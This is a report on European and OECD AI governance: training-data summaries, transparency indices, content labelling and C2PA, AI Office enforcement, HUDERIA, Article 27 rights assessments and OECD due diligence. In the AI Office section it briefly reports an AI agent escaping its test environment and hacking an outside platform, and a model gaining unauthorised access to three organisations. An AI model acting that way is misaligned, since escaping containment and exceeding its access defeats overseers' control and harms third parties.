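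The researchers assessed the five documents against 242 criteria, awarding full, half or no credit for each and giving more weight to the important ones. The summary for Apertus, a family of Swiss models, earned an A for transparency and an A+ for usefulness. Microsoft's document for its Phi-4 model earned a D and an F. Microsoft wrote that it follows the law on personal information where it should have stated whether it had trained the model on public data.

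By 7 August 2026, five days after the AI Office gained the power to fine developers, the number of summaries had risen to 39, according to AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026). Google, Anthropic, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI had each published at least one. Their legal duty had not changed since January, so the prospect of fines probably caused the increase.

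Most of the summaries gave little detail. The AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, two of whose members co-wrote the January study, gave them an average grade of about C for transparency and between C- and D for usefulness. No developer named the websites it had crawled. Most had used Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, but didn't state which version, so nobody can look up which pages they took. Mistral omitted the name of its crawler, which the owner of the cookery site needs. Many summaries were also hard to find. OpenAI put its summary on a general help page about the AI Act, separate from its model documentation.

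The Lab believes another 20 summaries are missing. OpenAI published one for GPT 5.6 Luna but none for GPT 5.6 Sol, and the Lab couldn't tell why. If Sol is a modified version of Luna, OpenAI may not have needed a second summary. The Lab found a summary from only one Chinese developer, MiniMax.

A low grade does not prove that a developer has broken the law. The grading method treats optional fields as compulsory, to reward developers who fill them in, and the same research group devised and applied the criteria. The missing website names are more serious because the template explicitly requires them.

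### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies on how much they disclose about their main foundation model, which means roughly the same as a general-purpose model. The latest edition, described in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), uses 100 indicators. Of these, 34 concern the resources used to build the model, such as data, labour and energy. Another 30 concern the model and its release, including whether outsiders tested it for risks beforehand. The other 36 concern its use, including how many people use it and whether the company discloses serious incidents.

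The researchers contacted 23 companies and scored 13. Seven of the 13 submitted reports on their own practices. For the other six, including Anthropic and Mistral, the researchers gathered public information with help from an AI agent and checked its findings by hand.

| Edition | Companies scored | Average out of 100 | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 |
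| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 |

IBM's 95 is the highest score in any edition. xAI and the image generation company Midjourney each scored 14, the lowest in 2025. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's website, reports that Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI earned no points for basic information about the model, such as its size. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests used to measure the model's abilities. Without this information, readers can't tell whether a high test score shows ability or only that the answers were in the training data.

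The drop from 58 to 41 exaggerates the decline in openness because the team changed the indicators in 2025 and made several of them stricter. Also, only 30 per cent of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74 per cent a year earlier. But some companies did withdraw information. AI21 Labs disclosed its computing power, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. Mistral's score fell by 37 points, Meta's by 29 and OpenAI's by 14.

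Companies that had signed the EU code scored slightly higher on average than those that hadn't, although Mistral signed and scored near the bottom. The difference is weak evidence that the code works, because the team finished scoring within three months of the code's publication and companies that are already open may be more willing to sign.

A signatory could follow the transparency chapter fully and still score badly on the index, because the index rewards public disclosure and the Model Documentation Form goes to authorities and business customers. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* raises the same concern. It found that 13 organisations had made uneven progress in publicly documenting the effects of their models, while companies were sharing more information in private. No 2026 edition of the index seems to have appeared by early December.

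### Telling people about AI

Article 50 of the Act requires companies to tell members of the public when they are dealing with AI and to mark what the AI produces. Providers must build some of these measures into their systems, and deployers must inform the people who see the results.

| Situation | Who must act | What they must do |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot or another system that interacts with people | Provider | Make sure it tells people that it is AI, unless this is obvious |
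| AI-generated text, images, audio or video | Provider | Put a machine-readable mark in the output |
| A system that recognises emotions or sorts people by biometric data | Deployer | Tell the people exposed to it |
| A deepfake | Deployer | Label it so that people can see or hear that it is artificial |
| AI-generated text on a matter of public interest | Deployer | Disclose that AI produced it, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility |

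These duties began on 2 August 2026, with one exception. Providers with systems already on the market had until 2 December to add machine-readable marks, according to a report in the Chinese news outlet Yicai that cites the law firm Morgan Lewis (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). The fine for a breach can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The second code of practice supports the rules on marking and labelling. It is also voluntary, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026). Two working groups drafted it, one covering marking and detection by providers and the other covering the labelling of deepfakes and certain texts by deployers, according to the Commission's *First draft of the Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-generated Content* (2025). Jones Day's *European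 Commission Publishes Final Code of Practice on Marking and Labelling* (2026) predicts that the code will become an important reference point for compliance with Article 50.

More than 180 organisations had signed the code on AI-generated content by the time the transparency duties began, according to EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026). That is many times the number that signed the general-purpose code. Far more companies use generative AI than develop general-purpose models, so the code on AI-generated content had many more potential signatories.

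Several authorities share enforcement of Article 50. The AI Office supervises a system if the same company developed both the system and its underlying model, as with ChatGPT, or if the system is part of a very large online platform. The European Data Protection Supervisor covers the EU's own institutions, and national authorities cover everything else. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had told the Commission which office would be their single point of contact, 高 reports. Enforcement against a small advertising agency that posts a false video may therefore be weaker in some countries than in others.

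A "made with AI" label doesn't help a woman whose face someone has put on a pornographic image. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) therefore adds a ban on AI systems intended to generate realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban also covers systems that foreseeably produce such material because the provider has not taken reasonable precautions. It took effect on 2 December.

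### C2PA and how marks get lost

A provider can mark an image by attaching a signed record to the file, hiding a signal in the image itself, or doing both. OpenAI attaches records that follow the C2PA standard and also adds SynthID, a watermark that people can't perceive but software can detect. C2PA is an open technical standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, a group founded in 2021 whose first members included Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC. Companies often call C2PA records Content Credentials.

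When someone generates an image with a tool that supports C2PA, the tool records facts about the image, such as when it was created and that an AI model created it. The tool then calculates a hash of the image, a short code that would be different if anyone changed the image. It adds the hash to the record, signs the record with a secret digital key, and stores the signed record in the image file. A certificate identifies the company that holds the key.

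Anyone who receives the file can open it in software that recalculates the hash and checks the signature. If someone has altered the image without updating the record, the hashes won't match. If an editor crops the image with a tool that supports the standard, the tool adds a new signed entry that refers to the earlier one, so the edit history stays with the file. The signature shows who issued the record and that it hasn't changed since, but not whether the record was true when it was issued.

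The record is easy to lose because it is stored alongside the picture rather than in it. A screenshot copies only the picture. Many social networks discard the record when they compress uploaded files, and anyone who wants to deceive people can delete it. An image without a record may therefore be a real photograph or an AI image that has lost its record. A watermark is more likely to survive a screenshot or compression, but it holds much less information, and heavy editing can destroy it. Some tools combine the two, using the watermark to find a stored copy of the lost record.

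Tests by journalists in 2025 suggest that most viewers never learn what the record contains. In October, reporters at The Washington Post uploaded an AI-generated video with Content Credentials to eight social platforms. Only YouTube told viewers that the video wasn't real, and it put the notice in the description. Indicator, a publication, posted about 500 AI-generated items on several large platforms in the same period, and the platforms correctly labelled roughly 30 per cent of them. Both tests took place before Article 50 applied, and platforms may have improved since. But Article 50 places its duties on the providers and deployers of AI systems, and does not itself require a social network to keep a mark that a provider has added.

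Human rights groups worry instead that records might reveal too much. WITNESS, an organisation that helps people film abuses, has taken part in discussions of C2PA since its early days. A camera that supports the standard can record the time, the place and the device. If someone films police violence, these details could help prove that the footage is real, but they could also lead the police to the person who filmed it. WITNESS has therefore argued that nobody should have to reveal their identity to be believed. It has also warned that viewers may come to distrust real footage from people whose phones can't add credentials, and that governments could make the records compulsory.

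The C2PA standard does not require a person's name, and users can remove some details from a record. This protects careful users of well-designed software, but someone filming in a hurry may never look at the settings. The danger is smaller for entirely AI-generated content, since the Act only requires a mark showing that the content is artificial, and the provider does not need to name the person who typed the prompt.

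### What the AI Office has done

Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand documents from the developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models and order changes. The Commission can also restrict a model's access to the EU market and fine its developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The Office has limited staff for this work, with 36 people in its evaluation unit when the powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

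The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by the lawyer Andreas Mätzler. Some developers of the most advanced models had to explain how they protect their models against theft, what access they give to outside evaluators and how they monitor use after release. The Office also asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The companies included developers that had not published a training summary or had not answered earlier informal questions.

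If a company ignores such a request, the Commission can send a second one and fine the company if it still doesn't answer. The Commission did not publish the list of recipients. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv only that some developers of the most advanced models were among them.

Two security incidents that summer made the requests more urgent. An OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that providers should get their advanced models under control and that the EU could withdraw or recall a model in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

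In October, Euronews reported that the AI Office had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about these incidents because it found the documents they had volunteered insufficient. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays the report, adds that legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers the incidents. One likely difficulty is that the Act's duties mostly apply to models placed on the EU market, and the OpenAI agent was still in a test environment.

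By early December 2026, four months after gaining its new powers, the AI Office had not announced any formal investigation or fine under them. That is a short time for a case of this kind, so the lack of action doesn't yet show that the Office is lenient. People can send it complaints through an online form, and staff of AI companies can report violations through a separate confidential channel.

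The requests about copyright may have the most effect on what the public can read. If the AI Office accepts summaries that don't name any websites, other developers will have little reason to name theirs. The Office can insist on the names without settling any difficult legal question, because they are already part of its template.

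## HUDERIA and the EU's fundamental rights impact assessment

Two European instruments deal directly with assessing what an AI system may do to people's rights, which neither a training summary nor a "made with AI" label requires. HUDERIA is a voluntary method from the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, including every EU country. From December 2027, Article 27 of the EU's AI Act will legally require some deployers to assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before they first use it.

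HUDERIA covers risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. A Council of Europe committee that sat from 2019 to 2021 began work on it and asked the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, to prepare the original proposal. The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026) combines the general method, which governments approved in February 2025, with the first set of detailed resources, which they approved a year later. Public bodies and companies can use all of its parts or only some, and can change their order.

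### Context-based risk analysis

The first part, the context-based risk analysis (COBRA), is meant to identify where a system might do harm and how much further work it needs. One example in the 2026 resources is a regional employment agency that uses software to filter and prioritise about 10,000 applicants a year for short-term public-sector contracts. Suppose such an agency has trained its software on five years of past hiring decisions and is testing it before launch.

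The agency starts with preliminary scoping, in which it writes down what the software is for, what data it uses, how much staff will be involved in each decision, who may be affected and who is responsible for what. People with different specialisms, including some without a technical background, should do this together.

Next, the agency looks for risk factors, which are conditions associated with a higher chance of harm that don't necessarily cause it. The COBRA resources contain questions about the system's application, design and deployment. The table paraphrases some of them and adds invented answers.

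| Question | The agency's answer |
|---|---|
| Will the system perform a high-impact function, whatever its sector? | Yes, it affects who gets work |
| How many people could it affect? | About 10,000 a year |
| Do the data come from a field with a history of discrimination? | Probably: past recruiters preferred people with unbroken careers |
| What other approaches could meet the need? | A simple check of required qualifications, or more staff |
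| Do the data represent the people affected? | Few past applicants declared a disability |
| Could human oversight be an illusion? | Yes, staff in the trial rarely opened applications with a low rank |
| How directly does the system take or inform decisions? | Very directly: employers never see applicants with a low rank |

The agency then maps the possible impacts. The resources describe 17 areas of concern, from physical integrity to the rule of law, and match them to sectors. For public employment services, the suggested areas include privacy, equality, labour rights, and freedom of assembly and association. This prompts the agency to check whether its software marks down applicants who mention trade union work.

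A private employer might miss that risk. The resources list employment again under private-sector services, but omit assembly and association there. The lists are illustrative, and a careful assessor would read both, but a company that treated the private-sector list as complete would not be prompted to consider trade union members.

In the last step, triage, the agency makes an initial estimate of how serious and how likely each impact is, then decides whether to continue the assessment. It can stop if the system is unlikely to affect anyone's rights, or abandon the system if it is incompatible with those rights.

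The agency uses a set of "zero questions" to help it make this decision. It considers whether existing methods would solve the problem better, whether the system would meet its needs, and whether the effects would be fair across groups. It also considers whether the data are good enough, whether it has the staff and money to manage the risks, and how someone could misuse the system. Its answers on fairness and data are worrying, so it goes on to the other parts of HUDERIA before launching anything.

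### Stakeholder engagement

In the second part, the agency decides whom to consult and how. It should consider including people who face disproportionate risk, are especially vulnerable to harm, or have little influence over the system's design. Applicants with long illnesses fit all three descriptions.

The agency's team also carries out a "positionality reflection", in which its members consider how their own backgrounds affect what they notice. For example, if everyone on the team has a permanent job and an unbroken career, they may not think to ask how the software handles a two-year gap in someone's work history.

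The team then sets objectives for the consultation, chooses a method and carries it out. Suppose it interviews 15 applicants with disabilities and meets a local patients' group. They point out that the application form has nowhere to explain a gap, so the software cannot tell whether an applicant was having chemotherapy or taking a long holiday. The team might have missed this even after months of examining its training data.

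However, the agency could skip the whole step and still use the rest of HUDERIA. The Council of Europe lets the authorities or the project team decide whether and how to consult. The edition printed in April 2026 also did not yet include the detailed resources for this step, which a Council of Europe committee was due to develop later that year.

### Risk and impact assessment

In the third part, the agency works out how each harm could happen and then rates its scale, scope, reversibility and probability. The first three together make up severity, much as they do in the UN Guiding Principles.

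To assess the scale of the harm, the agency considers who would suffer most. Losing a three-month contract disappoints some applicants, but someone returning from a long illness may lose their only way back into work.

Scope includes the number of people affected and how long the effects last. It also includes each group's level of exposure, meaning the proportion of the group that the system harms. Suppose staff recheck the trial results by hand and scale them up to a full year:

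| Group | Applicants | Wrongly given a low rank | Level of exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with a long gap due to illness | 500 | 300 | 60% |
| Everyone else | 9,500 | 950 | 10% |

A person with a long gap is six times as likely to be wrongly ranked low, even though most of the errors affect people without a gap. The agency would miss this difference in exposure if it only counted errors. It should also consider cumulative effects, because the same people may fail everywhere they apply if neighbouring agencies buy the same software.

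Reversibility is low, because a short contract may be over by the time a rejected applicant complains. Finally, the agency estimates the probability of harm from data, expert judgement and knowledge of the context.

HUDERIA contains no formula for combining the four ratings. Users may devise their own numerical score, risk matrix or set of rules. The Council of Europe suggests only that, for human rights, the method may take into account both grave harms to a few people and lesser harms to many.

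The choice of method can change which problem the agency addresses first. Suppose it rates two problems from 1 to 4, where 4 is worst. One is the low ranking of people with gaps. The other is a fault that makes thousands of applicants upload their certificates twice.

| | Low ranking of people with gaps | Repeated uploads |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | 3 | 1 |
| Scope | 1 | 4 |
| Difficulty of reversal | 3 | 1 |
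| Probability | 3 | 4 |
| Ratings added | 10 | 10 |
| Ratings multiplied | 27 | 16 |

Adding the ratings makes the problems equally urgent, which seems wrong. Multiplying them gives a more sensible order, but the results still have no clear meaning, since nothing shows that a harm rated 4 is twice as bad as one rated 2. The agency might do better with a simple rule, such as giving priority to any harm that is both serious and hard to reverse, however few people suffer it.

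Other methods in Europe avoid totals. Rijo (2026), in *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing*, describes one for EU-funded researchers, who rate likelihood and severity for each right on four levels. They use no numerical scores and don't average across rights. This seems wise, because averaging could let a good result for privacy hide a bad one for equality.

### The mitigation plan and the decision

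In the fourth part, the agency chooses what to do about the harms. HUDERIA ranks the options from most to least preferred:

1. avoid the harm by changing the system or the way people use it
2. mitigate the harm, so that it is smaller
3. restore the people affected to a situation like their earlier one
4. compensate them, if nothing else is possible or effective

Restoring or compensating people becomes relevant once a system is in use. If the agency had already launched its software, it could have invited the 300 applicants to apply again. Because the software is still in a trial, the agency can still avoid or reduce the harm.

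The agency first removes career gaps from the data. In a new test, the exposure of people with gaps falls from 60 per cent to only 35 per cent, because the software can still infer a gap from the dates of earlier jobs. The agency then considers having staff read every low-ranked application, which would work but would take almost as long as reading all the applications without the software.

At this point HUDERIA's users can return to the zero questions, such as whether existing methods would solve the problem better. In this case they probably would, so the agency drops the ranking and keeps only an automated check for required qualifications, such as a driving licence. It plans to review the check regularly, and earlier if something relevant changes, such as the law or the kinds of people who apply.

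HUDERIA makes this decision easier to reach but does not force it. Another agency with the same figures could keep the ranking, promise a yearly review and still say it had used HUDERIA, because the method requires no particular result and has no auditor or certificate that could be withdrawn.

### A voluntary method beside a binding treaty

The Council of Europe also has a treaty on AI, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law. Governments adopted it in May 2024 and opened it for signature that September. It will bind the states that ratify it, and one chapter requires them to have measures for managing the risks and impacts of AI systems.

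HUDERIA is legally separate from the Convention. The Council of Europe describes it as guidance without legal effect, which courts and governments are not meant to use to interpret the Convention. A state can adopt HUDERIA, adapt it or choose another method, as long as it meets its obligations under the Convention. A company that follows HUDERIA therefore gets no equivalent of the presumption of conformity that comes with a harmonised standard.

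The Convention had 21 signatories after Albania signed on 15 June 2026, according to the Council of Europe (2026). They are 15 of its member states, the EU, Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay. Signing shows support but does not by itself bind a state to the treaty's obligations. Only the EU had ratified the treaty by late October, according to the Dutch government database Overheid.nl (*Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*).

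The treaty needs five ratifications, including three by Council of Europe member states, according to the encyclopedia entry *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. It enters into force on the first day of the month after a three-month wait following the fifth ratification. Even if four more ratifications had arrived in late October 2026, it could not have entered into force before February 2027, so it was not in force in December 2026.

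The treaty applies directly to public authorities and to private companies that act on their behalf. Each party must also address the risks from other private companies, either by applying the treaty's main principles and obligations to them or by taking "other appropriate measures" that fit the treaty's purpose.

Declarations in the Dutch database show that Norway and the EU will apply the treaty's principles and obligations to private companies, the EU through the AI Act. Ukraine has chosen other measures, which its declaration does not specify. Letting governments choose probably made the treaty acceptable to more of them, but a rejected job applicant may have much stronger protection against a private employer in one country than in another.

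### The Ukrainian pilot

Ukraine was the first country to try HUDERIA on real products. Its Ministry of Digital Transformation began a pilot with a national webinar in September 2024 and ran it into 2025. Each company had a mentor with a legal focus who helped it complete the assessment.

*From Treaty to Practice*, by Leslie and Klymchuk, gives no total number of systems but lists six kinds of product: a video analytics platform, assistive tools for people managing autism or recovering from trauma, a career planning tool, a fitness app that uses computer vision, a program that fills in doctors' reports, and a platform for analysing open-source intelligence. Several of these handle sensitive data, so the group was a reasonable test of the method.

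The participants asked for basic training in human rights, a way to check compliance with the EU's AI Act alongside HUDERIA, and more concrete examples of how severe a risk is for different groups. The organisers responded to the first request during the pilot with an introductory presentation. The requests suggest that the companies struggled to apply the method even with a mentor, though Leslie and Klymchuk don't report that anyone found it too burdensome.

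The 2026 resources partly meet the request for examples. For instance, they illustrate the number of people a system might affect with cases ranging from a charity with 60 employees to an identity platform covering more than 50 million people. They include no similar range of examples for the severity of harm, which is harder to judge.

In August 2025 the ministry added HUDERIA to the services of its AI sandbox, a programme in which companies develop products with expert support. A later project is meant to produce simplified assessment tools, documentation templates and a prototype that uses AI to help with evaluations, according to the Council of Europe's *Ukraine Sandbox for AI and Blockchain Startups*. Simpler tools should help small companies, but if an AI system drafts the answers, a company could complete the form without the discussion that would have revealed a problem.

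The pilot is weak evidence about HUDERIA's results. Leslie worked at one of the institutions that developed HUDERIA, and Klymchuk advised the Ukrainian government, so both had reasons to present the pilot favourably. Their account is enthusiastic, but it doesn't describe any product that a company changed or dropped because of its assessment, or report how many hours the work took.

To train more people, the Council of Europe launched the HUDERIA Academy in June 2025 for participants from four continents. It also held separate sessions for companies. This training should help with the lack of knowledge that the Ukrainian participants described.

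### Who must carry out an assessment under Article 27

The EU's version is narrower but compulsory. Article 27 applies to high-risk AI systems in areas such as hiring, education and credit, but not critical infrastructure. It covers public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and any deployer that uses AI to score people's creditworthiness or to assess risk and set prices in life and health insurance.

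| Deployer and system | Does Article 27 apply? |
|---|---|
| A public employment agency that ranks job applicants | Yes |
| A private retailer that ranks job applicants | No, unless it provides a public service |
| A bank that scores loan applicants | Yes |
| An insurer that prices life insurance | Yes |
| An insurer that prices car insurance | No |
| An electricity company that uses AI as a safety component of its grid | No |

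Leaving out private employers like the retailer creates a large gap, since most people work for private employers. An applicant rejected by the retailer's software has the same interest in fair treatment as one who applies through the public agency. The software's provider must still manage risks to fundamental rights, but it may know little about the retailer's applicants or how recruiters use the scores.

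### What the assessment must contain

The amended text of Article 27, reproduced in *Fundamental rights impact assessment for high-risk AI systems*, lists what the assessment must contain. The deployer must describe the process in which it will use the system, how long and how often it will do so, and which groups of people the system is likely to affect. It must identify the specific risks of harm to those groups, using information from the provider. It must also describe its arrangements for human oversight and what it will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain.

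The article does not require the deployer to rate severity, compare results between groups or consider whether it should use AI at all. The employment agency could report that people with career gaps are at risk, name a complaints officer and launch its ranking. It would then have covered the points on the list, even though it might be breaking discrimination law.

The European Parliament's June 2023 version would also have required the assessment to identify the specific risks to marginalised and vulnerable people and to include detailed plans for reducing harm, according to A&O Shearman, a law firm. The final text concentrates on what the deployer will do after something goes wrong and, apart from human oversight, requires little about prevention.

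The deployer must complete the assessment before first using the system and update it when the facts change. In similar cases, the deployer can rely on an earlier assessment or one carried out by the provider. This saves work when several offices use the same software in the same way. But a provider has a commercial interest in finding few risks, and an assessment of a hiring tool in one city may be a poor guide to its effects in another.

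The European Union's 2026 amendments also let deployers refer to相关 parts of a data protection impact assessment, or copy them into the fundamental rights impact assessment. EU law already requires a data protection impact assessment for high-risk uses of personal data. The two assessments overlap because both describe the system and the people affected. The danger is that deployers will copy the privacy analysis and add only a few lines on discrimination.

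### Notification, the template and the start date

After the assessment, the deployer notifies its national market surveillance authority of the results and submits a completed template. There is an exception for systems that an authority has allowed onto the market urgently, for example for public security. The deployer does not need the authority's approval before using the system.

In November 2026 the template existed only as a draft. The AI Office has to produce it as a questionnaire, including through an automated tool. The European Commission invited comments on the draft in *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*. In April 2025 ENNHRI, the European network of national human rights institutions, called for meaningful public consultation on the template and guidance on carrying out an assessment (ENNHRI, 2025). The invitation partly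 meets the first request, though its value depends on whether the Commission changes the draft.

Lawmakers postponed the rules for high-risk systems, so the duty now starts on 2 December 2027. Under a grace period that the European Union clarified in 2026, organisations can keep putting a type of system into service without additional obligations if the first unit was lawfully on the market before the start date and the design has not changed. A bank using an unchanged scoring product from 2026 could therefore argue that it owes no assessment in 2028.

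Penalties are also uncertain. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, lists the duties whose breach can lead to the same fines that providers face, but the list does not include Article 27. Member states must set their own penalties for other breaches and can decide how far to fine public authorities. The employment agency might face a fine in one country and only an order to complete its paperwork in another.

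### Early tools and evidence

No deployer has yet had to complete an Article 27 assessment, so there are no results to study. The EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) has come closest to studying current practice. It interviewed AI experts and people who provide or use AI systems in Germany, Ireland, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden about high-risk systems (FRA, 2025). Interviews can show what organisations already do and where they are unsure, but not whether an assessment makes a system fairer. In the report's foreword, FRA urged governments and companies to start preparing whatever happened to the deadline, and argued that assessing rights also leads to better technology.

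Catalonia has produced some of the most practical material. In October 2026 its data protection authority, APDCAT, released a free desktop program in which a deployer rates four risk indicators for each right affected (Rijo, 2026, *APDCAT releases free tool scoring AI impact on fundamental rights*). DPD en xarxa's *DPIA-FRIA Model Template* combines the data protection and fundamental rights assessments in one 64-page document, though a small public office may find even the combined assessment demanding.

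Legal scholars and rights groups have been trying to set expectations before the official template is final. Mantelero (2024), in *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act*, traces the origins of the duty and proposes the main elements of a model template. His later advice for researchers, *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026), includes a section on participation. The Commission published this advice, but Mantelero notes at the start that it is not official EU guidance. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law and the Danish Institute for Human Rights have also published a guide. According to CADE's *ECNL and the Danish Institute for Human Rights publish guide*, it aims to make the assessments a meaningful part of how organisations run their systems.

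### Can organisations assess themselves?

Under both HUDERIA and Article 27, the organisation that wants to use a system also assesses its risks. The employment agency may have spent a year's budget on the software and promised results to politicians before it starts its assessment. Its staff can then produce a favourable report without lying, by choosing a convenient comparison, rating an uncertain harm as unlikely, or deciding that a harm is easy to reverse.

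Defenders can reply that only the agency knows enough to do the first assessment, because it knows who applies, how staff use the rankings and what happens to people who complain. An authority that studied every system in such detail before launch would delay useful ones for months. A written assessment also creates a record, so if the agency identified the risk to people with career gaps and ignored it, a court or journalist may later ask why.

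This is a good argument for letting deployers write the assessment, but not for leaving it unchecked. Under Article 27, the authority receives the completed template, which may not include the test data needed to find a mistake. The authority could still learn a lot by choosing a few assessments at random and asking for the evidence behind them. An equality body could also investigate, because the European Union left intact the powers that bodies protecting fundamental rights have under other laws to request information directly from companies.

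The public will see less than the authorities, because Article 27 does not require the assessment to be published. The AI Act requires public authorities, but not banks and insurers, to enter a summary of the findings in an EU database that is mostly open to the public. HUDERIA's criteria for engagement include communicating the findings and action plans publicly, though this too is optional.

Privacy and the risk that people will game a system are reasons to keep some details confidential, but not to withhold everything. A bank could publish the groups it considered, the harms it found and the changes it made without revealing how its model calculates a score.

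Participation is the weakest point of both instruments. Under Article 27, the deployer must identify the groups likely to be affected but does not have to consult them. The Act's preamble only suggests that deployers could involve representatives of those groups, independent experts and civil society organisations. HUDERIA's advice on consultation is much fuller, but its users can also leave consultation out.

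Compulsory consultation would have drawbacks. Small public offices have little money for it, patients' groups could receive hundreds of invitations a year, and a deployer that had already made up its mind could hold a meeting and ignore what it heard. But the employment agency in the example learned about the missing space on its form from 15 interviews, a modest expense for a system that affects 10,000 people a year.

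The AI Office cannot add a duty to consult, but it could use the template to ask deployers whom they consulted, what those people objected to and what the deployers changed as a result. A deployer that had consulted nobody would have to report that to the authority.

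## The OECD's due diligence guidance and companies' own human rights assessments

An assessment under HUDERIA or Article 27 covers one AI system, while human rights due diligence covers a whole company, as well as the contractors who label its data and the customers who use its software. In February 2026 the OECD, an organisation of 38 mostly wealthy countries, published voluntary advice on how to carry out this due diligence, the *OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*.

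The OECD's 2026 guidance builds on the OECD Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises, in which governments make recommendations to companies on subjects such as human rights, labour and the environment. Governments have committed to promoting these Guidelines, but companies don't have to follow them. The 2026 guidance applies the OECD's existing general six-step due diligence method to AI.

### Which companies it addresses

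The OECD sorts companies into three groups by what they do, and a large company may belong to all three. Microsoft, for example, runs data centres, develops AI systems and uses them in its own offices.

| Group | Examples | An early task |
|---|---|---|
| Suppliers of inputs | Data labelling firms, cloud companies, chip makers, investors | Find out what kinds of AI their customers are developing |
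| Companies that design, develop, deploy or operate AI systems | Model developers, software suppliers, firms that adapt someone else's model | Keep a register of their AI systems and learn the risks of each |
| Users | Banks, retailers, manufacturers | List every use of AI in the business and decide which ones need a closer look |

The OECD's guidance covers a wider range of businesses than the EU's AI Act, whose main duties fall on providers and deployers. An investor in an AI company has no duties under the Act simply as an investor, but the OECD expects the investor to question the company about risks to people and, if necessary, to file shareholder resolutions or sell its stake.

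### The six steps

One of the OECD's scenarios is about a company that sells software for monitoring workers. The software analyses camera footage, emails and internal messages, and can flag staff who often make negative comments about their employer.

In the first step, the seller adopts a policy on responsible conduct and makes specific managers and staff responsible for carrying it out. It should involve workers and trade unions in writing the policy, and can consider compliance when evaluating its employees.

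The second step is to find the risks. A seller with thousands of customers can't study all of them closely, so it looks first at the areas where harm would be most severe and most likely. It could train sales staff to flag risky orders for review before approval. In the scenario, one prospective customer has reportedly been fined for unlawful union busting and for monitoring workers without their informed consent, so its order should not be approved automatically.

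The seller also has to work out its own part in any harm. If it supplies this customer, which then uses the software to identify and dismiss union organisers, the OECD considers the seller to have contributed to the harm, because the software's design made such use likely, the software lacked safeguards, and the customer's record gave warning of it. In a variant, a university gets the software for a study of productivity and then secretly monitors its own staff. Here the OECD finds no substantial contribution, because neither the stated purpose nor the customer suggested a problem. That seems lenient, since the software can flag critical employees whoever buys it, and the OECD tells companies in the same guidance to consider foreseeable misuse.

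A company's part in a harm can also grow over time. In another scenario, a developer buys labelled medical images from a contractor whose workers suffer psychologically from viewing them. At first the developer is only directly linked to the harm, but if it keeps buying and does nothing, it may come to contribute to it.

In the third step, companies stop or reduce the harm. The seller could remove the feature that flags criticism, refuse some customers or write restrictions into its contracts. After a sale, it can still pressure a customer by withholding updates or technical support. Ending the relationship is a last resort, and the OECD accepts that it is sometimes impossible because there are so few chip makers and developers of general-purpose AI.

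The fourth step is to check whether these measures worked, and the fifth is to publish the policies, the main risks found, the reasons for prioritising some of them and the results. The OECD doesn't expect companies to reveal information that could endanger their competitive position, unless investors need it. The last step is to provide remedy, which for the dismissed organisers could include compensation for lost earnings.

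For each step of due diligence, the OECD lists the matching provisions in other AI frameworks and related rules. It names 18 documents for the first step but only seven for remedy, and the seven do not include ISO/IEC 42001 or the EU's AI Act. A company that has followed either may have done much of the early work and still have no plan for providing remedy to people it has harmed.

OECD Watch, a network of civil society groups, called the guidance useful but was disappointed that it fails to identify the many risks that AI poses to people and the environment. The OECD chose not to tie the guidance to particular risks so that it would not go out of date. That is a reasonable aim, but companies with little human rights experience may most need a list of risks, and the OECD could have updated one online. It was already planning a web tool for comparing national frameworks with the guidance,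 according to AusNCP's *OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, a notice from the Australian government's contact point for the Guidelines.

### Complaints to a National Contact Point

Nobody audits companies against the AI guidance. The only way to complain is through the National Contact Points, the offices that governments maintain to promote the OECD Guidelines and deal with alleged breaches. Any person or organisation can file a complaint with the contact point in a country where the company is based or operates, about the company's conduct anywhere in the world. The complaint has to allege a breach of the Guidelines, but the contact point can use the AI guidance to help interpret them.

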